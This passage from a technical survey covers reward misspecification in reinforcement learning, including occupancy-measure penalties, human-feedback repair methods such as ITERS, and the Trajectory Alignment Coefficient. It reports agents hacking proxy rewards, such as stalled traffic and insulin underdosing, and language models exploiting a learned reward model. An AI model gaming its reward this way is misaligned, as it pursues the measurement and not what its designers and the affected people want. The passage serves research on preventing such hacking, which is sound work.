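Comparing actions alone can miss a drift that builds up over time. In the insulin environment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes almost the same actions, but over thousands of steps the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of divergences including KL, penalties based on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in true return. However, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model writes one response to one prompt, because the response does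 not affect which prompts come later.

Changing from KL to chi-squared divergence makes the penalty grow faster. If the agent visits a state 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, the KL divergence uses the logarithm of 1,000, or about 7, while the chi-squared divergence uses 1,000 itself. The proxy reward for such a state would have to be far higher to make the visit worthwhile.

Nobody can compute occupancy measures exactly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step, which is larger the more easily the discriminator can tell the two apart. They alternate between training the discriminator and training the policy.

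At the best strength for each of the four environments, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions raised the true return above that of the reference policy. It closed 84% of the gap between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward in the traffic environment, and 86% in the insulin environment. In the tomato grid, the agent scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 of the policy trained on the true reward, which was presumably not optimal. In the pandemic environment, the true return rose only from −12.26 to −11.17, closing 11% of the gap. The best variant of the penalty there, which used states alone and the KL divergence, closed 21%.

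Penalties on actions also prevented the worst behaviour, but improved less on the reference policy. The chi-squared version did better than the reference policy in traffic (−1.29 thousand) and slightly better in the tomato grid (6.24), but slightly worse in the other two environments.

In the language-model task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty cut the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. These two medians are close, but the KL runs were less reliable. Another language model compared each run's responses with those of the starting model. One of the five KL runs won only 12% of these comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs won about half.

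### When the penalty fails

A suitable penalty strength is hard to choose without knowing the true reward, which is needed to calculate the correlation r in the formula for λ. For the results above, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and used the true reward to pick the best. In traffic, the best strength for the penalty on states and actions gave a true return of −1.15 thousand, while a quarter of that strength gave −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as no penalty. In the insulin environment, five times the best strength gave −113.3 thousand, which is worse than the reference policy. The theorem does not rule this out, because it limits the harm only when training finds a policy whose proxy gain exceeds its penalty.

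In several environments, the chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions. A person could also watch the agent at a few settings and reject those that lead to obviously bad behaviour, but that reintroduces human feedback, and none of these experiments measured how much would be needed.

A more serious problem is that a poor reference policy can put the best route out of reach, however accurately the proxy scores it. If the reference driver never takes B, the theorem does not cover agents that do, and the penalty on B is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee an improvement that requires states the reference policy never visits. They also constructed cases in which a policy that stays within states the reference policy visits improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the lower bound never rises above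 zero.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore built their experiments around weak reference policies. Their tomato robot imitates a policy that waters three tomatoes. A strong penalty keeps the robot close to those three, and a weak one lets it go to the sprinkler. They argue that with such a policy, no penalty strength is likely to lead to near-optimal behaviour, so the proxy has to change. In their tests, repairing the proxy with comparisons did better than these penalties, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and strength.

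*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* addresses another weakness, namely that the penalised agent still optimises one fixed proxy. Its method trains the agent to maximise its return under the worst of all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy, much as robots in Lavaland planned for the worst sampled reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a designer can read the worst-case reward as a set of weights, which could show what kind of error would do the most damage.

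### What the benchmarks leave out

These four environments are a small sample, and the researchers chose the errors in them by hand, selecting ones that lead to reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by contrast, four of the nine proxies examined, including both for Riverraid, did not lower the true return as agents became more capable. Because all four proxies in the later set are faulty, a program that flagged every reward function would get a perfect score. The set therefore can't be used to measure how often a method raises false alarms or damages a reward function that was already good enough.

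The training settings also make reward hacking more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned theirs mainly to ensure that agents without a penalty would exploit the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started their tomato agents from random behaviour because agents that started from the reference policy did not hack the original proxy. These choices make sense for testing a remedy, but they mean the benchmarks can't be used to estimate how common reward hacking is in ordinary use.

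Most of the resulting failures are also extreme. The proxy-trained traffic policy has a true return 25 times as bad as the reference policy's, and anyone who saw the stationary cars would know something was wrong. The environments provide little evidence about smaller errors. An error that makes behaviour 5% worse, for example, would be harder to notice and might need many more answers to locate.

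The "true" reward in these benchmarks is only the reward function that the researchers chose to hide. In the insulin environment, one group's true reward became the next group's proxy. Each simplifies what a doctor or patient would want, which surely includes both health and cost. In the language-model task, the "true" reward is itself a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it for comparison because they found that it could be hacked with enough optimisation.

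Nobody has used these four environments to test how well people detect the errors. In the repair experiments on them, a program compares whole trajectories by their true returns and makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that collecting that many answers from experts would cost too much. Some of the comparisons would also be very hard for a person. A pandemic run has 192 steps with 312 measurements each, and an insulin run is so long that the researchers split it into three pieces to save computer memory. A doctor would need a summary of such a run, and the design of the summary would determine which errors the doctor could see.

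## Letting people mark a mistake and explain it (2023 and 2024)

Outside the benchmarks, designers mostly look for errors by hand. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the function and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

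### How experts fare by trial and error

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward function in one-hour sessions. All had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an in-depth course on it, and 17 were doctoral students. In the task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and has to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

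A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been correct. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards. In the end, 53% submitted a function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

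The main cause was that participants rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink forever, which collects about 0.3 a step, or roughly 60 in an episode. An agent that goes to eat risks a long walk back at −1 a step.

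Participants also tended to fit the reward function to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a function that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, rankings of 5,196 reward functions at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had almost no correlation. Bad behaviour can therefore come from a poor match between the reward function and the algorithm, and a designer who edits the reward in response may spoil a correct function.

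The study covers only one very simple gridworld, but errors are presumably no easier to avoid in larger tasks. Muslimani and colleagues later gave practitioners a score that measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's rankings. Language models can also write and edit reward functions in place of the designer, though someone still has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is what the designer wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that use language models in this way.

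### Marking a bad stretch and giving a reason

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that edits the reward function automatically but relies on a person to judge the agent's behavior. ITERS repeats the following steps.

1. The agent trains on the current reward for 10,000 or 20,000 steps.
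2. The program shows the person the ten trajectories that score highest under that reward. If the agent is exploiting an error, it will probably show here.
3. The person marks the start and end of a bad stretch, up to five or seven steps long, and says what is wrong with it. The reason can be a feature, the actions taken or a rule, such as more than five orders in a week.
4. The program creates 10,000 similar examples by keeping whatever the person named and randomising everything else.
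5. A neural network learns from these examples to predict how often the person has marked a given stretch.
6. Training resumes with the reward r = r_proxy − λm, where m is the network's prediction for the last few steps and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the first penalty is too weak to change the agent's behaviour, the person marks the same mistake again and m grows. The penalty is meant to change which policy is best, and it can do so because it is not a difference of potentials. The person only has to recognise bad behaviour, whereas someone who corrects an agent's actions has to know a better action.

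In the earlier example of three routes, someone who marks the playground stretch of route A and names the playground has located the error, the proxy's reward of 7 for crossing it. The repair may still be incomplete. If each mark lowers the playground's reward by 1.5, three marks bring A's proxy return down from 10 to 5.5, and the car switches to B, which has 6. The car no longer crosses the playground, so the person has nothing left to mark, and the playground's reward stays at 2.5. If B is closed, the car will cross the playground again, because A's proxy return is still higher than C's, which is 3.

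Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks. In the gridworld task, the proxy reward was −1 for stepping forward, +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for turning, so an agent trained on it only turned in place.

| Task | Missing from the proxy | Behaviour marked | Average number of marks | Most trajectories shown | Shown per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Cost of turning | Four turns in a row | 3 | 500 | 167 |
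| Inventory management | Cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 | 300 | 69 |
| Highway driving | Cost of changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 | 500 | 4 |

With a suitable λ, the agents in the first two tasks did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the highway, the agent changed lanes about as rarely as one trained on the true reward. The researchers plotted lane changes because the overall returns differed too little to show the effect, so this result is little evidence of whether the agent drove better in other respects.

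They chose λ by hand from three or four values per task. The weakest penalties didn't correct the behaviour within the rounds allowed. In the gridworld, the strongest penalty worked more slowly than the second strongest, perhaps because it also penalised good actions.

A program supplied all the marks and reasons. It marked exactly the behaviour the proxy had omitted, and it always named the right cause. The researchers left testing with real users for future work.

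### The cost of viewing

Gajcin and colleagues counted only the three marks, not the trajectories a person might have to watch to make them. ITERS ran for 50 rounds in the gridworld and showed ten trajectories in each, so a person in the program's place might have had to watch 500. At ten seconds each, that would take over 80 minutes. The time could be lower, since a person may stop once the agent behaves well.

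In ITERS, most viewings in the gridworld and the inventory task produced no mark, which matters when comparing its query budget with that of a method that uses comparisons. A comparison takes two trajectories and always produces an answer, so watching 500 trajectories in pairs would yield 250 comparisons. An unmarked trajectory is also informative, because the person watched it and found nothing wrong, but the program doesn't add it to the network's examples. Using these trajectories would take no extra time from the person, although some would contain mistakes the person had missed.

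On the highway, the person would spend less time searching and more time marking. Cars can weave between lanes in many ways, at any speed and in any traffic, so the network needed far more examples to recognise weaving.

Some errors don't show on screen. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained simulated robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own score at 0.78 for robot arms handling objects on a table, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from a video, so a viewer might see nothing to mark. With only two raters, the exact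 correlations are uncertain, but more viewers would have the same difficulty judging force.

### Judging the program's reasons

Unlike ITERS, in which the program learns from a person's explanations, *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has the program explain its reward function to a person, called the tester, who judges the explanation.

Their example is a car that learns a reward function from ranked trajectories. The driver in these trajectories always stops for people walking dogs, but no dog appears alone. Suppose that failing to stop for a person with a dog should reduce the reward by 10. Weights of −5 for the person and −5 for the dog fit the data, but so do weights of −10 and 0, and a car that learned the second pair would ignore a stray dog. Both pairs give every training trajectory the same return, so comparing these trajectories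 can't distinguish them, but a tester who sees the weights can tell them apart immediately.

The program uses the Bradley-Terry model to compute a probability distribution over reward functions from the ranked trajectories. It takes the most probable function and picks a state from the training data. It then shows the tester that state's reward and a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number measuring its influence on the reward. If the tester rejects this explanation, the program samples another reward function from the distribution and shows its explanation. The tester picks whichever of the two explanations is closer to the correct reasoning. The program then rules out every reward function whose explanation is closer to the one the tester didn't pick than to the one they did, and repeats the process until the tester approves its explanations for all the test states.

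When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the simplest attribution is the weights themselves. If similarity means the angle between two sets of weights, choosing explanation 1 over explanation 2 leaves only the weights w for which

w·(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂) > 0,

where ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the weights shown in the two explanations, scaled to unit length. This removes a half-space, just as a comparison of trajectories does. One choice between explanations therefore provides no more than one bit, the same as a comparison. The advantage is that explanations can differ in ways that the available trajectories do not. They can even expose a missing penalty for lava before the agent has met any, provided that lava is on the list of features.

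Mahmud and colleagues applied the logarithmic count for random comparisons to randomly generated pairs of explanations, with the same optimistic assumption about halving. They note that real explanations may not be random in the way the proof requires. In their experiments, accuracy levelled off at 64 pairs for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. These pairs were added to 128 and 1,024 ranked trajectories respectively, the points at which more trajectories had stopped helping.

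They also proved that one exact explanation from the tester is enough when the reward is a weighted sum. But that explanation consists of all the true weights, so it is the reward function itself.

Across five small domains, the method did well in situations missing from the training data. In a version of Lavaland, the average return rose from −7.72 without explanations to −2.50, the best possible. In the dog-walking task, it rose from −4.19 to −2.01, where the best possible was −2.00. The results depended heavily on the form of the explanation. With saliency maps, which show how strongly each feature matters but not whether it is good or bad, the dog-walking return fell to −15.6. The program had learned that dogs were important but not that it should stop for them.

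Mahmud and colleagues averaged these results over 60 random seeds and report no human testers. Like the half-space test, their method assumes that every answer is correct. It also assumes that the tester can tell which features make a state good or bad. *Tell me why* (2024) mentions another limitation, that people have to be able to understand the features. This is plausible for dogs and lava, but less so for the hundreds of measurements in the pandemic simulation. In a follow-up, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the same researchers plan to use explanations in ordinary language and to develop guarantees that allow for testers' mistakes.

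### Asking what the designer expected

A designer may also have written a reasonable reward function for an environment that differs from the real one. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) therefore call a reward function misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the real environment violates any of the designer's expectations about which states the agent will visit.

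They argue that there may then be no true reward to recover. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the designer has mixed them up. If the reward can depend only on which switch the agent presses, any reward function the designer would accept makes the agent press the wrong one. A reward for being in the safe state would work whichever switch leads there.

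Their algorithm deals with two kinds of expectation, states the agent must visit and states it must avoid. It assumes that the designer's reward function would work perfectly if the designer's beliefs about the environment were true. The program can then reason backwards:

- If some optimal policy visits a state in the environment as the designer imagines it, the designer cannot want the agent to avoid that state.
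- If some optimal policy skips a state there, the designer cannot require the agent to visit it.

This leaves two lists: states that no optimal policy visits, which might be forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits, which might be required. The program finds both by linear programming, then looks for a policy in the real environment that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If there is one, the program makes no queries. Otherwise it finds the policy with the smallest total violation and queries the person about the states involved, with questions such as "do I need to avoid s?". Each answer either confirms a requirement or removes it, and the program searches again.

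Suppose the designer of the routing car believed the playground gate was locked. With route A impossible, the best route under the proxy is B, so the program lists B as possibly required, and A and C as possibly forbidden. The gate turns out to be open, but B is consistent with both lists, so the car takes it without asking. If B is closed, the program has to ask. Once the person answers that B isn't required, A is forbidden and C is allowed, the car takes C. The person only has to give these three answers and doesn't have to watch the car drive.

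Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid world in which the designer was wrong about something, such as the position of obstacles or the existence of a moving walkway. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 in a five-by-five grid to 14.25 in an 11-by-11 grid. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which uses no questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method violated none, but the program took its answers directly from the correct lists, so none could be wrong.

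The program also needs to know what the designer believes about the environment. In these tests, the researchers gave it those beliefs directly, but they cite other work on learning them.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes designers correctly foresee what their reward function will lead to in the environment they imagine. Booth and colleagues' participants knew how their grid worked, and more than half still got this wrong. One participant's function, for example, made the agent drink forever. No optimal policy under that function eats, so the program would list eating as possibly forbidden. An agent that stays at the water satisfies both lists, so the program would ask no questions and leave the error in place. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an extension for designers who plan imperfectly, which puts more states on the lists, but they tested only the basic version.

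### What happens when the diagnosis is wrong

A correct explanation can contain far more information than a comparison. Suppose one of 20 features is at fault and each is equally likely. Someone who names the right one provides log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, while a comparison that the person gets right 95% of the time provides at most 0.71 bits. If the person names the right feature only half the time, and the errors fall evenly on the other 19, the answer still provides 1.2 bits, which is more than the comparison does.

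But a program can benefit from unreliable explanations only if it allows for errors, and neither ITERS nor the method of Mahmud and colleagues does. Suppose someone marks the stretch across the playground but gives low speed as the reason. ITERS then creates 10,000 examples of slow driving in random places, and the car learns to avoid driving slowly, even outside schools. A mistaken comparison would have added only one wrong answer. A correct reason can also be too broad. Frequent lane changes may be bad in general but necessary to avoid a crash, and ITERS loses that distinction when it randomises the other cars. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their randomisation is simple and hope to generate more realistic examples.

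None of these three studies measured how often people diagnose an error correctly. The closest evidence comes from Booth and colleagues, who found that half of their participants named an error they had noticed at least once before changing their reward function. Those participants had to find new numbers as well as the error, so naming the error alone may be easier.

One remedy is for the program to suggest what it may have misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this to robots that learn from demonstrations. If a robot arm passes a laptop at very different distances from one demonstration to the next, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping a cup upright. The robot picks out features, such as this distance, that vary unusually widely, tells the person which ones it is unsure about and asks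 for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or with no guidance. The person no longer has to work out what the robot has misunderstood, but the robot can ask only about features already on its list.

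## Scoring a reward function against a set of comparisons (2025 and 2026)

A designer who has identified which feature of a reward function is wrong still has to choose new numbers. Doing this by trial and error means retraining the agent after every edit to see whether it helped. Computing a score from the reward function and a fixed set of human answers would take a fraction of a second. Earlier measures either required the true reward or gave only a yes-or-no answer.

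### Distances and yes-or-no checks

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) each define a distance between two reward functions. Computing either distance requires no training, and potential-based shaping does not change the result. The distance from the proxy to the true reward would measure how wrong the proxy is, but a designer rarely has the true reward, as Muslimani et al. point out. Distances are still useful in benchmarks and for checking a shaped version of a reward function that the designer already trusts.

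*How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (Knox and MacGlashan, 2024) describes checks that rely on human judgements instead. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. If the car crashes after four stretches, its return is 3, while a parked car's is 0, so the reward function ranks the crash higher. Of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, seven ranked crashing halfway through a drive above never leaving the parking space. This check needs only one human judgement, that staying parked is better than crashing, which hardly anyone would dispute.

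A second check is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. In the earlier driving example, the return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the chance of a safe trip, the two options tie when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. An agent with this reward function would therefore drive as long as it crashed on fewer than one trip in six. Changing the crash return to −100 only lowers this threshold to one trip in 11, and lowering it to one in 100,000 would require a crash return of about −1 million. Knox converts such rates into kilometres per collision and compares them with those of human drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

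A designer can use either check to prove that a reward function is wrong, but not to determine which of two imperfect reward functions is closer to what the person wants.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, a program ranks the same pairs by their returns under the reward function, and the score measures how well the two sets of rankings agree:

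σ_TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. Pairs that tie for both are not counted. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation from 1945, and ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of pairs ranked in opposite ways.

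In the three-route example, routes A, B and C have proxy returns of 10, 6 and 3 and true returns of 2, 5 and 4. The proxy's ranking matches the person's for the pair B and C, but not for A and B or for A and C, so the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

A tie lowers the score less than a mistake does. If a reward function ranked A correctly against both B and C but gave B and C equal returns, it would score 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If it instead ranked C above B, it would score 1/3. A reward function that is zero everywhere ties every pair, which makes the formula zero divided by zero, so its score is undefined.

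The score counts all pairs equally, including those that don't affect what the agent ends up doing. Lowering A's proxy return from 10 to 5 sends the car along B, the best route, but the proxy still ranks A above C, so its score is 1/3. A proxy that ranks C first, B second and A third also scores 1/3, but only this second proxy is misspecified, because it sends the car along C. Muslimani and colleagues count the lower ranks deliberately, because an agent that learns while doing its job behaves in mediocre ways before it improves, and the reward function should steer it correctly during that period too.

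The score can also miss errors in how a reward function weighs risk. With a crash return of −50, the reward function gets one of the six pairs wrong, ranking the earlier driver who crashes on one trip in ten above the parked car, and scores 4/6, or 0.67. With a crash return of −100, it gets a perfect score of 1, although it still ranks a driver who crashes on almost one trip in 11 above the parked car. The score doesn't detect this because the comparisons don't include a driver who crashes less often than one trip in ten, such as one trip in 20.

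Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the score unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, as long as both runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Suppose instead that B starts in a state with a potential of 4 and C in one with a potential of 0. Shaping then lowers B's proxy return from 6 to 2, below C's 3, which changes the score but not the agent's best policy. Comparing runs with a common start avoids this problem.

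Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless when runs never end, because it raises every return by the same amount. When runs end at different times, as they do in most tasks with a goal or a crash, the constant favours longer runs and can change both the score and the best policy.

### Choosing between two reward functions

The first user study used the grid with food and water from Booth and colleagues' study of how practitioners design rewards. A program ranked 12 trajectories by how many steps the agent spent without hunger. Muslimani and colleagues showed this ranking, with video clips, to 11 practitioners and told them that it came from an expert. In each round, participants picked one of two reward functions. Each participant completed four rounds under each of three conditions: the reward functions alone, the functions with their scores, and the scores with a plot of the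 disagreements.

When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time with the scores and 95% with both the scores and the plot. They also reported a lower mental workload, and 82% found the added information the most useful.

Choosing between the two functions in each pair was easier than designing a reward function. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better function averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, and agents trained on the other averaged fewer than two. The study gives no evidence about whether the score can separate two functions of similar quality. The expert's ranking also contained no mistakes, since it came from the same measure used to determine which answer was right.

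To test whether 12 trajectories are enough, the researchers compared the scores of 54 reward functions on random sets of 12 with their scores on 1,200. The two rankings of the reward functions had an average correlation of 0.83, which rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. Sorting 12 trajectories takes a person about 30 comparisons and gives the preferred trajectory in all 66 pairs, as long as the person's preferences are consistent. The researchers drew equal numbers of trajectories with low, medium and high true returns, which a designer without the true reward could only approximate by eye.

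### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. In the simulation Lunar Lander, an agent fires its engines to land a craft between two flags. Eleven practitioners had to choose weights for eight given features, including distance to the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers had picked the better run in each of 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each adjustment, everyone saw the returns of the runs under their current weights, and six participants also saw the score.

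Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of trials for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it, but results varied widely within each group. Without the score, one participant's agents succeeded 99% of the time and the other four participants' agents never did. With it, three participants reached 99% or more, and the others 60%, 17% and 0%. The reported p-value of 0.042 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same 11 results gives about 0.08. Participants with the score found the work easier (2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point workload scale) but made almost as many adjustments (an average of 44 against 50).

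Muslimani and colleagues do not state whether the score on screen used the 15 pairs that participants saw or all 148. Their final scores include 0.61 and 0.24, which 15 pairs cannot produce if the person never declares a tie. With 148 pairs, 29 and 56 disagreements give these values. If the score on screen also used all 148, the group that saw it benefited from almost ten times as many human answers as the other group could see. Some of its advantage would then come from the extra answers, and the rest from having a single number to improve.

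The scores themselves were a poor guide to how well the trained agents landed.

| Reward function | Score | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander's standard reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant who saw the score | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant who did not | 0.64 | 99% |
| Participant who did not | 0.68 | 0% |
| Participant who saw the score | 0.73 | 17% |
| Participant who saw the score | 0.81 | 99% |

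The standard reward disagrees with the researcher on about 28 of the 148 pairs, yet its agents always land. In some of those pairs, both attempts fail. For example, the researcher preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash, because the quick crash saved fuel. Ranking two crashes incorrectly lowers a reward function's score as much as ranking a crash above a landing. Some low success rates may also result more from agents' difficulty in learning than from errors in the reward. The participant who scored 0.73 rewarded a safe landing with 1,000 and ignored everything else, and an agent that rarely lands by chance learns little from such a reward.

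### Training a reward function on the score

Since people needed dozens of adjustments, the researchers also had a program choose the weights. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for gradient-based training because it changes in jumps, whenever a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

average over pairs of y · tanh(αΔG),

where ΔG is the difference in return between the two runs, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. As α grows without limit, the average approaches the original score, provided there are no ties. For the three routes with α at 1, it is already −0.335, close to −1/3.

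Soft-TAC differs from the standard method, cross-entropy training on the Bradley-Terry model, in how strongly it responds to answers the reward function cannot fit. If the reward function ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 4, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.98, near its maximum of 1, while the Soft-TAC gradient has a magnitude of 0.0013. One mislabelled pair can therefore hold back cross-entropy training throughout, but it soon has almost no effect on Soft-TAC training.

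Muslimani and colleagues proved that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers do not change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC. If people reverse 30% of their answers to some pair, that pair's average contribution shrinks to 40% but keeps its sign, so ranking the pair correctly is still the best choice. The proof applies to the average over unlimited answers and assumes that some candidate reward function fits all the correct answers. It fails for any pair that people get wrong more often than right. The experiments used an α of 1, where the theorem gives no exact guarantee.

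Ignoring persistent disagreements is a drawback when repairing a written proxy. In the route example, the proxy's worst error is ranking A above B by 4. Soft-TAC training that started from this proxy would treat the person's preference for B much like an accidental click. The researchers avoided this problem by starting from random weights.

| Test | Source of the comparisons | Number | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy |
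|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | One researcher | 148 | 70% | 50% |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | Recorded lap times | 1,429 | 270.7 s | 277.7 s |
| Reacher, a simulated robot arm | Seven people's ratings | 8,880 to 11,181 each | Better for six of seven | Better for one |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Six people's ratings | 4,703 to 8,905 each | Better for three of six | Better for three |

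Only the difference in lap time was statistically significant, and a program had produced the labels for that test. In another test, in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, experts ranked recorded races from most aggressive to most timid, which yielded 118 comparisons. Soft-TAC used them to learn two weights, for overtaking and for collisions. The agents trained to be aggressive averaged 24 collisions per race, and the timid ones averaged one.

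The large numbers of comparisons for Reacher and Hopper come from far fewer ratings. For *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had asked people to rate single runs on a fixed scale, and any two runs with different ratings make a comparison. For Reacher, about 159 ratings per person became roughly 10,000 pairs. These pairs contain far less information than 10,000 separate answers would, since one misjudged run affects every pair it appears in. But Kharyal and colleagues argue that a rating can convey more than a comparison, because a comparison cannot express that both runs are bad.

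These experiments give more reason to doubt that the score predicts how agents will behave. The Lunar Lander rewards learned with Soft-TAC scored between 0.81 and 0.88, well above the standard reward's 0.62, but agents trained on them landed less often. In the lap-time test, the two methods scored 0.97 and 0.965, but their laps differed by seven seconds. Most of the timid reward functions scored −0.27, which without ties means they disagreed with about 63% of the comparisons, yet their agents still drove timidly. The score measures how well a reward function ranks the runs in a sample, but an agent's behaviour depends mostly on which run the reward function ranks highest among all those the agent could find.

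### What a small sample can establish

Even as a measure of ranking, the score is only an estimate. If a reward function disagrees with the person on a fraction d of all pairs, the chance that n randomly drawn pairs show no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives the highest disagreement rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence.

| Pairs, all in agreement | Disagreement rate could still be | Score over all pairs could be as low as |
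|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.98 |

The score is even less certain when there are some disagreements. For example, three disagreements in 15 pairs give a score of 0.6, but the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 4% to 48%, so the score over all pairs could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.91.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent and that the designer wrote the reward function before seeing them. The 66 pairs from a ranking of 12 clips overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than 66 independent pairs would. Tuning against the score weakens the evidence further, because the designer keeps whichever weights happen to fit the sample. If someone tested 44 reward functions on the same 15 pairs, one with a perfect score could still have a disagreement rate as high as 36%, even if all 44 were written in advance.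 A designer can avoid this by setting some answers aside and using them only once, on the final version.

The disagreement rate also doesn't measure how much damage a disagreement does. Suppose the clips come from a driver who takes route A on 2% of trips and B and C on 49% each. Only 7.5% of the pairs that show two different routes include A. The original proxy, which sends the car along the worst route, therefore scores 0.85 over all such pairs, and it has a 31% chance of scoring a perfect 1 on a random sample of 15. The half-space test handles rare cases like this better because the tester chooses the comparisons instead of drawing them at random.

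If the driver never takes A, the proxy scores 1 no matter how many pairs the person compares. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from one region of a task can fail to reveal errors elsewhere, and they recommend clips of clearly different behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. This helps here only if one of those agents crosses the playground, whereas an agent fully trained on the proxy being tested would cross it on every trip.

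## Repairing a reward function by comparing two policies (2025 and 2026)

Two methods from 2025 find errors in a proxy reward function by training an agent on it and asking people to compare the agent's runs. Both use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, then train the agent again with the corrected reward function. Because they keep the proxy, people's feedback doesn't have to cover what the designer has already written down.

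### Keeping the proxy and learning the difference

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add a learned term to a fixed starting reward:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀).

The starting reward r₀ can be a designer's best guess, a function written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The residual r′ is a neural network that takes the value of r₀ as an input. It learns from comparisons of short clips through the Bradley-Terry model.

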